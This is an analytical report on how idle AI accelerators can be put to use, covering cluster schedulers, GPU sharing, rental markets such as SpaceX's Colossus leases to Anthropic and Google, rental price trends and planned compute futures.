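Most of the interruptions and delays fall on low-priority users. On the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, about half of low-priority runs ended in an interruption, and at the worst times more than 90% did. Their system, GFS, forecasts urgent demand and lends out only the GPUs it predicts will stay free. In a simulation, promising low-priority jobs four uninterrupted hours instead of one raised their average wait from about 10 minutes to 52, because fewer GPUs were likely to stay free for that long.

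An elastic job can shrink when others need its chips and grow when chips are free. But *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing size often takes minutes, because the job has to save its progress, wait for its new set of chips, and reload. Suppose a job on eight chips borrows eight more, and each change of size takes five minutes. The original chips lose 10 minutes in all, and the borrowed ones do nothing for the first five, so the job gains only if it keeps the borrowed chips for more than 15 minutes. Elastic jobs can therefore use chips that are idle overnight, but not chips that are free for only a few seconds.

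The scheduler can also move jobs to close the gaps. In the four-machine example, it could move one job from the first machine to each of the other three. The first machine would then be empty, and the eight-chip job could start. Alibaba starts a new copy of a job before it stops the old one, so users see no interruption, but it doesn't move the 40% of tasks that are critical to the business. Finding the best set of moves took five minutes for 25 machines and two days for 100, so Alibaba settles for a good plan that takes less than two minutes to find. When Li and colleagues replayed two months of records, this method left 20.2% fewer partly filled machines. Moving jobs makes the free GPUs usable for larger jobs but doesn't add to their number, so this is not a 20% gain in capacity.

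None of this helps if a job holds a GPU and barely uses it. In that case, an operator can share the GPU among several programs, either by having them take turns or by dividing the hardware into fixed partitions. Programs that take turns can slow each other down, which is a problem for a service that has to answer quickly. Fixed partitions reduce this interference, but a program can't use idle capacity in another partition. If the programs belong to different customers, weak separation is also a security risk.

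Large models leave little room for other jobs on the same GPU. On Alibaba's cluster, generative models that serve users fill 94% of the GPU's memory but keep only 5% of its processor blocks active. Requests for part of a GPU made up 2% of the GPUs requested, down from 45% in 2020 records of an Alibaba cluster.

### Simulations and replays

*Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) simulated 1,000 jobs on eight machines with eight GPUs each. Running jobs in order of arrival gave 45.2% utilisation. The best policy gave 78.2%. It favoured short jobs and small ones, but raised the priority of jobs that had waited more than five minutes. A simpler rule that kept putting large jobs last gave 67.4%, but it left 156 jobs waiting for more than half an hour, against 12 under the best policy.

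Mamirov contrasts these results with a norm of about 50% in real clusters, taken from a 2019 paper by Jeon and colleagues. That figure is old and describes different clusters with different jobs, so the 45.2% from the same simulation is a better baseline.

Some of the simulation's other figures are hard to believe. The best policy supposedly finished 25.8 jobs an hour. In Mamirov's mix, the average job needs at least 3.65 GPUs and runs for at least 58 minutes. If large jobs run as long as small ones, that rate would take about 90 GPUs, but the cluster has only 64. The figure could be right only if the large jobs were mostly short, which would be unusual for training.

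Some jobs on Alibaba's cluster hold GPUs but never become ready to compute. Zhang and Liao tested a program that predicts which jobs will become ready, using facts such as job type and GPU model, and starts the most likely ones first. In a replay of past jobs, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 44% to 27%. The allocation rate stayed at 98.5%, but jobs that could run held about 30% more GPUs.

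The real gain could be much smaller. The 44% and 27% are averages over several levels of demand. When demand equalled the number of GPUs in the cluster, the improvement was only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 29.8 when demand was two and a half times that number. In Alibaba's records, 55% of jobs started without waiting, so there may often be no queue to reorder. The replay also doesn't track how long each failed job holds its GPUs.

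Liu and colleagues tried to fill much shorter gaps. They replayed requests to an AI coding service on a single GPU, which was busy 64% of the time. The median gap was about 2.6 seconds, far too short for preemption or resizing. Their system, SliceScheduler, cuts low-priority work into groups of model layers and runs them in the gaps. In a test on one server with eight Nvidia A16 GPUs, it produced 1.10 to 2.29 times as many tokens as the alternatives.

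The 2.29 comes from a comparison with a server that ran no low-priority work. SliceScheduler handled between 9% and 49% more requests than other ways of sharing the GPUs, partly because it can spread one low-priority job over whichever GPUs are free. When the researchers replayed four days of requests side by side, no more than 20% of the idle time overlapped, so a job that needed all four GPUs at once could seldom have run. The test covered only 30 minutes of requests to a small model, and Liu and colleagues estimate that their central planner could keep up with only about 64 GPUs.

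### Gains in working clusters

Alibaba's 155,410-GPU cluster provides the largest production figure. High-priority jobs take up 68% of its GPUs, and low-priority jobs raise the allocation rate to 93%, so 37% more GPUs have a job assigned. This isn't a before-and-after comparison, and preemption may have recovered less than the full 25 percentage points, because some of the low-priority jobs would probably have run at full price without cheap, interruptible GPU time.

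Even when most chips are allocated, they can be doing little work. In the same cluster, the median activity of processor blocks was only 6% for jobs that answer users' requests, which make up more than half of all jobs. The cluster excludes the training of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on dedicated hardware with less spare capacity for a scheduler to fill.

Duan and colleagues do compare the same cluster before and after a change. They report that allocation rates rose by 7% to 23%, depending on the GPU model, between January and October 2024, after Alibaba introduced GFS, and that the interruption rate fell below 10%. But their evidence of the original problem, including the interruptions that ended half of low-priority runs, also comes from October 2024, so one of the dates is presumably wrong. Demand may also have grown over those nine months, which would have raised allocation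 under any scheduler. The result is encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Nvidia tried to reduce the number of GPUs that jobs reserved but didn't use. Some of these jobs were stuck, some were only processing data on CPUs, and some were interactive sessions that people had left open. Nvidia wrote a program that stops jobs after a long period without GPU activity, and let users adjust the limit for jobs that pause for good reason. Another tool looks for jobs that reserve a whole machine but use only part of it, and a third cancels queued jobs that nobody needs any more. Nvidia reports that idle waste fell from about 5.5% to about 1%.

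If these figures are shares of all GPU time, and other jobs used everything that Nvidia freed, the clusters gained about 5% more working time. This took little effort, since it required only monitoring and a few simple tools. Nvidia counted a job as idle only after an hour without activity, so the figures exclude shorter pauses. They also exclude the more common problem of jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently.

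### Why the gains can't be multiplied

Gains from different layers often can't be multiplied, because they use the same idle time or the same supply of waiting jobs. Suppose urgent jobs hold 70 of a cluster's 100 chips and keep them busy half the time, doing 35 chips' worth of work. A scheduler that puts low-priority jobs on 25 of the 30 free chips raises the total to 60. A system that instead fills the short gaps on the 70 chips might also add 25 chips' worth and reach 60. Each is a 1.71-fold gain. Multiplying them gives a 2.94-fold gain, or 103 chips' worth of work, which is more than the 100 chips can do.

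Adding the gains gives 85, which is at least possible. But if only 30 chips' worth of low-priority work is waiting, the two systems together reach 65, a gain of 1.86, and the second system adds only five chips' worth to what the first achieved. Gains from half-price overnight requests can overlap in the same way, since those requests may use the same quiet hours as preemptible jobs.

Using one resource more fully can also reduce the use of another. Alibaba runs CPU-only jobs on its GPU machines to use idle processor cores. Li and colleagues found that the median activity of GPUs in training was 10% lower on machines where these jobs took up more cores than the GPU jobs did.

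## How do rental markets bring spare capacity into use?

A scheduler can give idle chips only to other jobs in the same organisation. If nobody there has work for them, the owner can rent them out, sometimes to a competitor. In the largest case so far, SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and within months had rented more than half of xAI's chips to Anthropic and Google.

### How companies rent accelerators

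SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. Rentals of less than three months include on-demand capacity, which customers can rent and give up whenever they like, and spot capacity, which the provider can also take back at short notice. Contracts of three months to about three years mostly serve smaller AI companies and ordinary businesses. Contracts of four or five years mostly serve the big AI labs, which take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough to power roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs.

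Contracts account for most of the money in the rental market, partly because they help providers borrow. A neocloud with a five-year tenant can borrow to build a cluster, because the rent will cover the loan even if market prices fall. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and passes the capacity on to a lab, so that the lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit. Many large clusters therefore have a tenant before they open. In spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

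Short-term renters often get leftover capacity, although some providers, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in serving them. An on-demand provider usually keeps the same price for long periods, so when demand changes, the number of rented chips changes before the price does. The provider also has to keep some chips free for new customers.

Spot rental lets the provider earn something from those free chips. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs, of which 800 are on contract, 120 are out on demand and 80 are free. If it rents out 70 of the 80 as spot capacity, the share of its GPUs with a customer rises from 92% to 99%. When a new on-demand customer arrives, the provider takes a GPU back from a spot customer. Amazon normally gives the spot customer two minutes' warning.

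Spot customers bear the risk of interruption, which grows with the number of machines a job needs. Suppose the provider takes back each machine about once every ten days, and each interruption sets the job back 45 minutes, with 30 minutes of work lost since the last checkpoint and 15 minutes spent restarting. A job on one machine loses 0.3% of its time. A job that needs 64 machines together stops when the provider takes back any one of them, about every 3.75 hours, and loses 20% of its time. If spot capacity is half the normal price, an hour of useful work costs about 50% of the normal price on the small job and 63% on the large one. The large job may also have to wait for a replacement machine, since providers take machines back when demand is high.

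The spot discount can also disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon.

### Marketplaces, subletting and used chips

Marketplaces save buyers and sellers the work of finding each other. Vast.ai lists machines from many owners. Renters can pay a fixed price, or bid for a machine and risk losing it to a higher bidder. SF Compute sells blocks of time on clusters and lets buyers resell hours they don't need. Compute Exchange matches requests for reserved capacity with more than 100 providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

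A company can also sublet chips that it rents. It still owes the cloud company the full rent, so it loses money if it can't find a subtenant or has to accept a lower price. The subtenant may lose access to chips it has already paid for if the main tenant stops paying the cloud company.

Owners can also sell chips they no longer want. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s, and it says buyers have asked for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. These figures are for requests rather than completed sales, and the company has an interest in making the market look busy.

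A used chip does no work while somebody removes, ships and reinstalls it. Suppose the old owner used a chip 20% of the time, the new owner will use it 60% of the time, and the move takes two months. The move loses 0.4 chip-months of work. The new owner then gets 0.4 chip-months more work from the chip each month than the old owner did, so the sale makes up the loss after one month of operation. If the new owner used the chip only 25% of the time, making up the loss would take eight months.

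| Arrangement | Who can end it early | Who loses money if the chips sit idle |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | The customer | The provider between customers; the customer while holding them |
| Spot | Either side, the provider at short notice | The provider between customers; the customer while holding them |
| Contract of months or years | Neither side, unless the contract allows it | The customer |
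| Sublet | Depends on both the lease and the sublease | The subtenant while the sublease lasts; otherwise the main tenant |
| Sale of used chips | Nobody | The new owner |

### What a rental changes

Rental markets can affect the supply of compute in three ways.

Rental markets can put idle chips to use. If an owner uses 600 of its 1,000 chips and rents out the other 400 to tenants with work for them, the same 1,000 chips do more work. But if a tenant hardly uses the chips it rents, the idle time has only moved from the owner to the tenant.

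Rental markets can also move chip hours to a tenant who gets more work from them. If a company runs 1,000 H100s at an MFU of 11%, the chips do the work of 110 running at full speed. A tenant that reaches 33% gets the work of 330, even though both companies keep every chip allocated all day. Prices push chips towards the tenant who earns the most from them, who often, but not always, uses them well. An advertising company with an MFU of 20% can outbid a drug company with an MFU of 40%, in which case the chips earn more money but do half the arithmetic they would have done for the drug company.

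Finally, rental markets can make companies more willing to buy chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour over its life, and an hour of use is worth $3 to the company, but the company has work for it only half the time. The chip brings in an average of $1.50 an hour, so the company doesn't buy it. If the company can rent out the other half of the hours at $1.20, the average rises to $2.10, and the company buys the chip. This adds to supply only once chipmakers have built the extra chips and someone has found the power to run them; it doesn't get more out of existing chips. If chip factories are already at their limit, the company may just take chips that another buyer would have had.

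SemiAnalysis describes a similar pattern among neoclouds, which rush to secure more hardware when rental prices rise. That tightens the supply of servers and pushes prices up further.

### Why many spare chips never reach the market

Spare chips often come in the wrong quantities. Ten owners with 16 spare GPUs each have 160 between them, but a customer can't use them for a 160-GPU training run because they are in ten different buildings. Conversely, SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest neoclouds no longer sell single servers, so a customer who needs only eight GPUs has to rent elsewhere.

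The network matters as much as the number of chips. In the simplest form of training across several servers, each server has to share its corrections with the others at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the corrections take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Each GPU in Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, has its own 400-gigabit link, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. A server with eight such links could send 140 gigabytes in about a third of a second, while a server with a single 10-gigabit connection would need almost two minutes. Researchers have found ways to send far less data, but for training, a cheap server with a slow connection is still a poor substitute for one in a cluster with a fast network. It can still be good for inference with a model that fits on one server.

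Moving the data to the chips also takes time. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours, so a customer who has to move that much data to a spare cluster that is free for only a day would have about two hours left to use it. If the customer's current cloud company charges 5 cents for each gigabyte that leaves, the move also costs $5,000. At the March 2026 price for one-year contracts, that would rent 64 H100s for 33 hours.

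Tenants also have to trust the hardware owner with their models and data. ARPU's *Megawatts for Rent* points out that a raw GPU at a start-up is of little use to a global bank whose compliance department insists on infrastructure certified by Microsoft or Amazon. Contracts help to some extent. Under its agreement with SpaceX, Google keeps all rights to its models and data, according to Asianet Newsable. But those rights don't stop a careless or dishonest hardware owner from copying the models, which is one reason a small marketplace seller can't easily win a large lab as a customer.

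Some contracts forbid tenants to resell the compute they rent, and cloud companies have good reasons for this. A tenant who resells at a discount competes with the cloud company for customers, and the company no longer knows who is running programs on its machines. Resale isn't a problem when the provider agrees to it from the start, as when a hyperscaler leases a cluster to pass it on to a lab.

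Hoarding is the hardest obstacle to remove, because in a shortage owners fear that they couldn't replace the chips they rent out. Before late 2025, neoclouds had plenty of chips and competed on price to keep them in use, according to SemiAnalysis. Rental markets are therefore better at finding users for providers' idle chips when compute is plentiful than at getting customers to release theirs when it is scarce.

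A fixed return date can make owners less afraid to rent out their GPUs. An owner who is sure of getting 1,000 GPUs back in six months risks much less than one who gives them up and hopes to find replacements. SpaceX's contracts contain something close to a fixed return date.

### The Colossus rentals

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory in Memphis and later added two more data centres nearby. Measured AI counts about 770,000 GPUs in all three: 220,000 in Colossus 1, 350,000 in Colossus 2 and 200,000 in Colossus 3. The company built them to train and run its own model, Grok, but Grok never attracted enough users to need so much hardware. In March 2026, Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users, against roughly a billion for ChatGPT.

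In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The contract covers about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. Google's price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, compared with $5.30 for Anthropic, but it also covers processors, memory and other equipment, and many of Anthropic's GPUs are older H100s. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models, pays another $150 million a month.

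One popular explanation for the Anthropic deal is that Colossus 1 was badly suited to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. The data centre has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the faster GB200s. In a training run that spans all of them, the GB200s finish their share of each step early and wait for the rest. The article attributes xAI's reported 11% MFU to this mixture of chips. Inference doesn't have this problem, because each group of chips can run its own copy of the model and serve its own users.

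The mix of GPUs in Colossus 1 can't by itself explain an MFU as low as 11%. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast. If every GB200 ran no faster than an H100, the data centre would still do 88% of the arithmetic it could do at full speed, so an MFU of 40% would drop to about 35%. xAI could have avoided even this loss by giving the GB200s separate jobs. Mixed hardware can also cause software and network problems, but most of the gap between 40% and 11% must have another cause, such as poor training software or idle chips. The 11% figure also reportedly covered around 500,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 has.

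The case that renting brings spare capacity into use is stronger for inference than for training, whatever made training so inefficient. Anthropic said it would use the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits and to stop slowing down paying users at busy times. It already had users waiting and didn't need the whole data centre to work on one job.

### Did SpaceX deliver the chips?

Deliveries to Anthropic had begun by the end of June. SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that the first stage of its new cloud contracts had brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. Nearly all of it probably came from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion.

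*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue from SpaceX's whole AI business rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in the third quarter. This revenue includes advertising on the social network X and other income. Anthropic and Reflection AI would have paid a combined $4.2 billion at their full rates, so the increase is consistent with rapid delivery of chips.

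It is less clear how many of Google's chips were delivered. The contract required SpaceX to install them in stages by 30 September, while Google paid reduced fees. If SpaceX missed the deadline, Google could end the contract after a further month or keep the chips already installed and pay proportionally less. SpaceX therefore bore most of the delivery risk. In October, KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* listed Google among the customers whose contracts were earning revenue, so some of the chips had probably arrived, but it doesn't say whether all 110,000 had.

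On 28 November, Musk wrote that Google wanted to rent more computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Google probably wouldn't want more if the first delivery had gone badly, but it had not commented on Musk's claim.

The contracts are also less firm than their length suggests. SpaceX put the combined value of the Anthropic and Google deals at more than $70 billion, but after an initial period either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about six months (the first three months plus the notice period), or $7.5 billion. Google's minimum from October is also about six months, or $5.5 billion, and Reflection AI's is worth $0.9 billion. These minimums total $13.9 billion, close to the $14.1 billion Fortune (2026) gives for SpaceX's new cloud agreements in the second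 quarter, so Fortune's figure probably includes only what the customers can't cancel.

Both sides accept some risk in return for flexibility. If Anthropic finds cheaper chips, SpaceX could have an empty data centre three months later. If Grok suddenly becomes popular, SpaceX can take its chips back, and Anthropic would have three months to replace them.

### What the rentals added to supply

Some of the chips in Colossus 1 were probably idle before xAI rented them out. According to the Mirae analysis, xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2 by then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the business as renting out unused capacity, and SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that the company had "monetized available compute capacity". This suggests that the rental mostly filled idle hours, though no one has published how much xAI was still using Colossus 1.

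Much of the other rented capacity was probably new. About 105,000 of Anthropic's GPUs must be outside Colossus 1, and Google's contract set a delivery date months ahead, which suggests that many of its GPUs weren't yet running when it signed. SpaceX's computing capacity grew from 1 gigawatt to 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter. Every cloud company builds data centres and rents them to customers. This adds to supply, but it doesn't show that a rental market can get more from existing chips.

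The gain from Colossus 1 depends on how much xAI was using it before and how much Anthropic uses it now. The figures in the next table are guesses, except for the size of the data centre and xAI's reported 11%, which may not apply to Colossus 1.

| MFU at Colossus 1 before | MFU under Anthropic | Change, in H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no jobs) | 8% | 24,000 more |
| 11% | 20% | 27,000 more |
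| 11% | 8% | 9,000 fewer |

The last case is plausible, because memory speed limits inference and even a well-run service can have a low MFU. The rental still might not be a mistake, since a chip that answers customers' questions at 8% MFU may do more useful work than one that trains an unpopular model at 11%. Anthropic would have to publish how many tokens it produces at Colossus 1 and how many hours the chips spend without requests to settle the matter. A company that rents chips to get through its busiest hours may well leave some of them idle at night.

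The deal's effect also depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. If Anthropic would otherwise have rented 300,000 H100-equivalents from another provider, the deal freed those chips for someone else. But in the tight market of May 2026, it probably couldn't have found that many, so its customers would have faced the old limits for longer.

xAI, meanwhile, kept building. SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter and expected to have more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. In November, it announced plans to spend over $74 billion on new sites in Texas and Arizona. Johnsen said that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. The Google contract makes this plausible. It brings in about $100,000 per GPU per year, while a Blackwell GPU costs $30,000 to $40,000 before the rest of the server, the building and the electricity. But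 Google's minimum term guarantees only about $50,000 per GPU, so SpaceX is betting that Google will stay or that someone else will take its place.

High rents like these give SpaceX a strong reason to buy more chips. It is hard to say how much they changed its plans, because xAI had already invested $12.7 billion in AI in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before signing any of these contracts. SpaceX raised about $86 billion when it went public in June, and named more AI computing as the first use for the money.

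Google treated the rental as a supplement to its own data centres. It called the SpaceX chips "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for its business AI service, and still planned to invest $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*.

### Meta's leasing plans

Meta is preparing to rent out some of its AI servers too. Zitron, the newsletter writer who argues that many AI chips are in storage, takes this as a sign that Meta doesn't need the computing power and perhaps built too much. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Bloomberg in remarks quoted by ARPU that Meta uses all its compute, and that outsiders offer so much for it that renting some out may pay better than using it. He says the idea was inspired by SpaceX's "short-term deals that are at a big premium". SpaceX signed one such deal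 in the summer, worth $6.7 billion over six months from October.

ARPU mostly agrees with Zuckerberg, because Amazon had just raised the price of reserved GPUs by 20%, which would make no sense in a glut. The increase is good evidence that the market as a whole was short of chips at the time, but little evidence about Meta, which could have bought more than it needed while everyone else was short. ARPU also notes that hardware can arrive before the products that will use it, in which case the surplus is temporary.

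Meta's other deals complicate Zitron's reading. Since late 2025, Meta has signed large contracts to rent computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A company with far too many chips would have little reason to do that, unless it signed before it noticed the surplus. Meta may instead have too much of one kind of capacity and too little of another, such as plenty of chips for training but too few near its users for inference.

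Meta's rentals are more likely to expand the supply of compute if Meta built too much, because tenants will then use chips that would otherwise sit idle. If Zuckerberg is right that every chip is busy, each hour that Meta rents out is taken from its own work, and total output rises only if the tenant makes better use of it. The premium that Zuckerberg describes also depends on the shortage. Rental prices were falling in late November, so outsiders may no longer offer Meta more than its own engineers can make from the chips.

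## What do rental prices and compute futures show, and do they add supply?

SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. About half of that increase came after late January. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall quickly, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work at a lower cost. Several exchanges now want to sell futures on these rents, and supporters argue that this would make it cheaper to build new clusters.

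### Prices since late 2025

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and customers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. Its index follows a single contract length, so it is a good guide to how the price changed. Advertised prices are a worse guide because they often change only after contract prices do.

The figures for the rest of 2026 come from other measures. Spot rents for Blackwell chips rose 48% between February and April, according to daily.dev's *ICE plans GPU compute futures with Ornn index partner*, but that is a news aggregator's second-hand summary. Amazon raised its prices for reserved GPUs by 15% in January and 20% later, a total of 38% if both rises applied to the same chips.

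EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 prices for mid-October. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which gives more weight to large rentals, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised on-demand rate, based on 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. These prices are 17% and 50% above SemiAnalysis' March figure of $2.35, but neither percentage is a sound measure of how much prices rose, because the March figure covers only one-year contracts.

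The latest prices, for 28 November, come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind them. The table's starting prices for October and November are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Measure | Chip | Period | Price per GPU-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 | +38% |
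| Completed neocloud rentals | H100 | 30 days to 16 October 2026 | $2.62 to $2.74 | +4.6% |
| "Implied" rental price | H100 | Week to 28 November 2026 | $2.89 to $2.95 | +2.1% |
| "Implied" rental price | H200 | Same week | $6.00 to $6.88 | +14.7% |
| "Implied" rental price | B200 | Same week | $9.09 to $9.52 | +4.7% |
| "Implied" rental price | B300 | Same week | $11.51 to $10.85 | −5.7% |

The Information reported falling rental rates in late November, but in this table only the B300 fell. The H200 figure is also odd, because the chip differs from an H100 mainly in having more and faster memory, yet it costs 2.3 times as much here and its price rose by nearly 15% in a week. Memory is valuable for inference, but the figure may also be based on very few deals. One week of data can't show whether the shortage is ending.

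### Can chips be idle while rents rise?

A rising rental price for an old chip shows that customers want more of those chips than owners will offer at the previous price. Rising H100 rents are therefore good evidence that few H100s went unrented for lack of customers in early 2026.

The rise in rental prices is poor evidence about what tenants did with their chips. Cast AI's readings of 5% GPU utilisation come from an overlapping period, and hoarding may have caused part of the rise.

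Rents can also rise because new servers become more expensive. SemiAnalysis says some memory prices were heading for four or five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers who would have rented those clusters had to compete for older chips instead. This probably pushed rents up further, on top of the effect of fast-growing demand.

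Customers who commit for longer normally expect a discount, but in April Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, found that long contracts were not much cheaper than on-demand rental and sometimes cost more. SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* presents this as a sign that customers cared more about having capacity than about saving money. They may also have expected rental prices to keep rising. Either way, customers had good reason to keep chips they weren't using.

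### How a compute future works

A futures contract fixes a price now for something at a later date. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, plans one contract for the H100 and one for the B200. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) explains that each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, equal to one GPU running non-stop for an average month.

Nobody delivers a GPU. The two sides settle in cash, based on Silicon Data's index of rental prices:

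payment to the buyer = contracts × 730 × (index at settlement − agreed price)

If the result is negative, the buyer pays the seller. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead. A one-cent change in the hourly price changes the value of each contract by $7.30.

Suppose a neocloud expects to rent out 1,000 H100s by the hour next June and worries that rents will fall. It sells 1,000 June contracts at a hypothetical price of $2.80.

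| Index in June | Rent from 730,000 GPU-hours | Futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.20 | $1,606,000 | +$438,000 | $2,044,000 |
| $3.40 | $2,482,000 | −$438,000 | $2,044,000 |

A neocloud that has sold futures gets the same total whether rents rise or fall, which makes it easier to show a lender that it can repay a loan. But the exchange collects losses on the futures every day, so if rents jump in March, the neocloud has to find the cash months before it earns the higher rent.

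The hedge also doesn't protect the neocloud against idle GPUs, because on-demand prices are slow to follow demand. If demand drops and every provider keeps charging $2.80 while a fifth of the neocloud's GPUs sit idle, it loses about $409,000 in rent and the futures pay it nothing.

A renter does the reverse. A start-up that needs 200 H100s in June buys 200 contracts at $2.80. If the price rises to $3.40, the start-up pays $496,400 in rent and receives $87,600 from the futures, so its net cost is $408,800, or $2.80 per GPU-hour. If every provider is sold out, the start-up still receives the $87,600 but has no GPUs.

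### Why compute is hard to price in advance

Storage limits how far the price of oil for future delivery can rise above today's price. If a barrel costs $70 today, and storing it for six months costs $3 including interest, the price for delivery in six months can't stay far above $73, because traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it for later delivery at a profit.

An unused GPU-hour is lost, so nobody can buy one in March and keep it until September. Today's rent therefore doesn't limit the September futures price. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, describes a working paper which concludes that compute futures reflect the rent traders expect plus a premium for risk. Long rental contracts may put an upper limit on the futures price. If a trader could rent an H100 for a year at $2.35 an hour and sell futures for all twelve months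 at $2.80, it could sublet the chip each month and keep the difference. Competition for that profit would push the futures price down, but the limit is loose because many tenants can't sublet.

There is also no stockpile to draw on in a shortage, so prices can jump. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, points out in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that electricity has the same problem.

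Chips also become outdated. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) warns that a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so a GPU promised for delivery in a year could be obsolete by then. New generations affect rents less than they affect the chips themselves, since some customers in 2026 were renewing two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price. Still, CME's longest contract would run for more than one generation, and it is hard to predict what an H100-hour will be worth in three years.

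Even a good index may not follow the price a particular firm pays, a problem known as basis risk. Suppose futures had already existed in November and had followed EconoTimes' prices exactly. After one week, a company that rented H200s and hedged with H100 futures would have paid 88 cents an hour more in rent and received 6 cents from the futures. A neocloud renting out B300s that had hedged by selling B200 futures would have lost 66 cents an hour on the falling rent and another 43 cents on the futures.

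### The delay and the rival contracts

In August, CME Group (2026) announced plans to launch both contracts on 5 October, pending regulatory review. Eight days later, the CFTC asked the public how it should treat compute futures. It noted that most of the money in the market moves through private deals whose prices it can't see, and that compute may not yet be standardised or traded widely enough to support futures. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*, stress that the CFTC was gathering information and proposed no new rules.

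Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. In September, the CFTC extended its review by 45 days to 9 November, as 정 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*. By late October, it had received more than 100 responses to its questions, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. The new deadline has passed without news of an approval, rejection or launch. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, strongly supports a compute derivatives market, so the agency will probably approve some version eventually.

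CME has several rivals. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans futures on an index of spot prices from the start-up Ornn, according to FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*. ICE also plans a contract on an index that adjusts computing capacity for energy use. Nodal Exchange (2026), which specialises in electricity futures, has announced contracts based on indices from Compute Desk. Architect is working with Compute Desk to let customers convert futures into GPU time, according to Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*. If all these contracts launch, they will split the trading between them, and each may have too few buyers and sellers to work well.

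### Would futures add supply?

Compute futures could add to supply indirectly, by making new chips easier to finance or by giving owners a reason to release old ones. Both effects would probably be small at first, and futures don't directly put any idle chips to work.

Kutler (2026) reports in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?* that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, argues that futures are essential to lowering the cost of capital. Wilson isn't neutral, since DRW is an investor in Silicon Data, but his argument makes sense because a hedge would reassure a lender in much the same way as a long lease.

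In a hypothetical example, a neocloud borrows $40 million to build a cluster of 1,000 B200s, and a hedge lowers its interest rate by two percentage points. The neocloud saves $800,000 a year, or about 9 cents per GPU-hour. That is 1% of the B200's November rental price, so the saving would rarely determine whether the cluster gets built. Futures would matter more if the lender refused to lend without a hedge.

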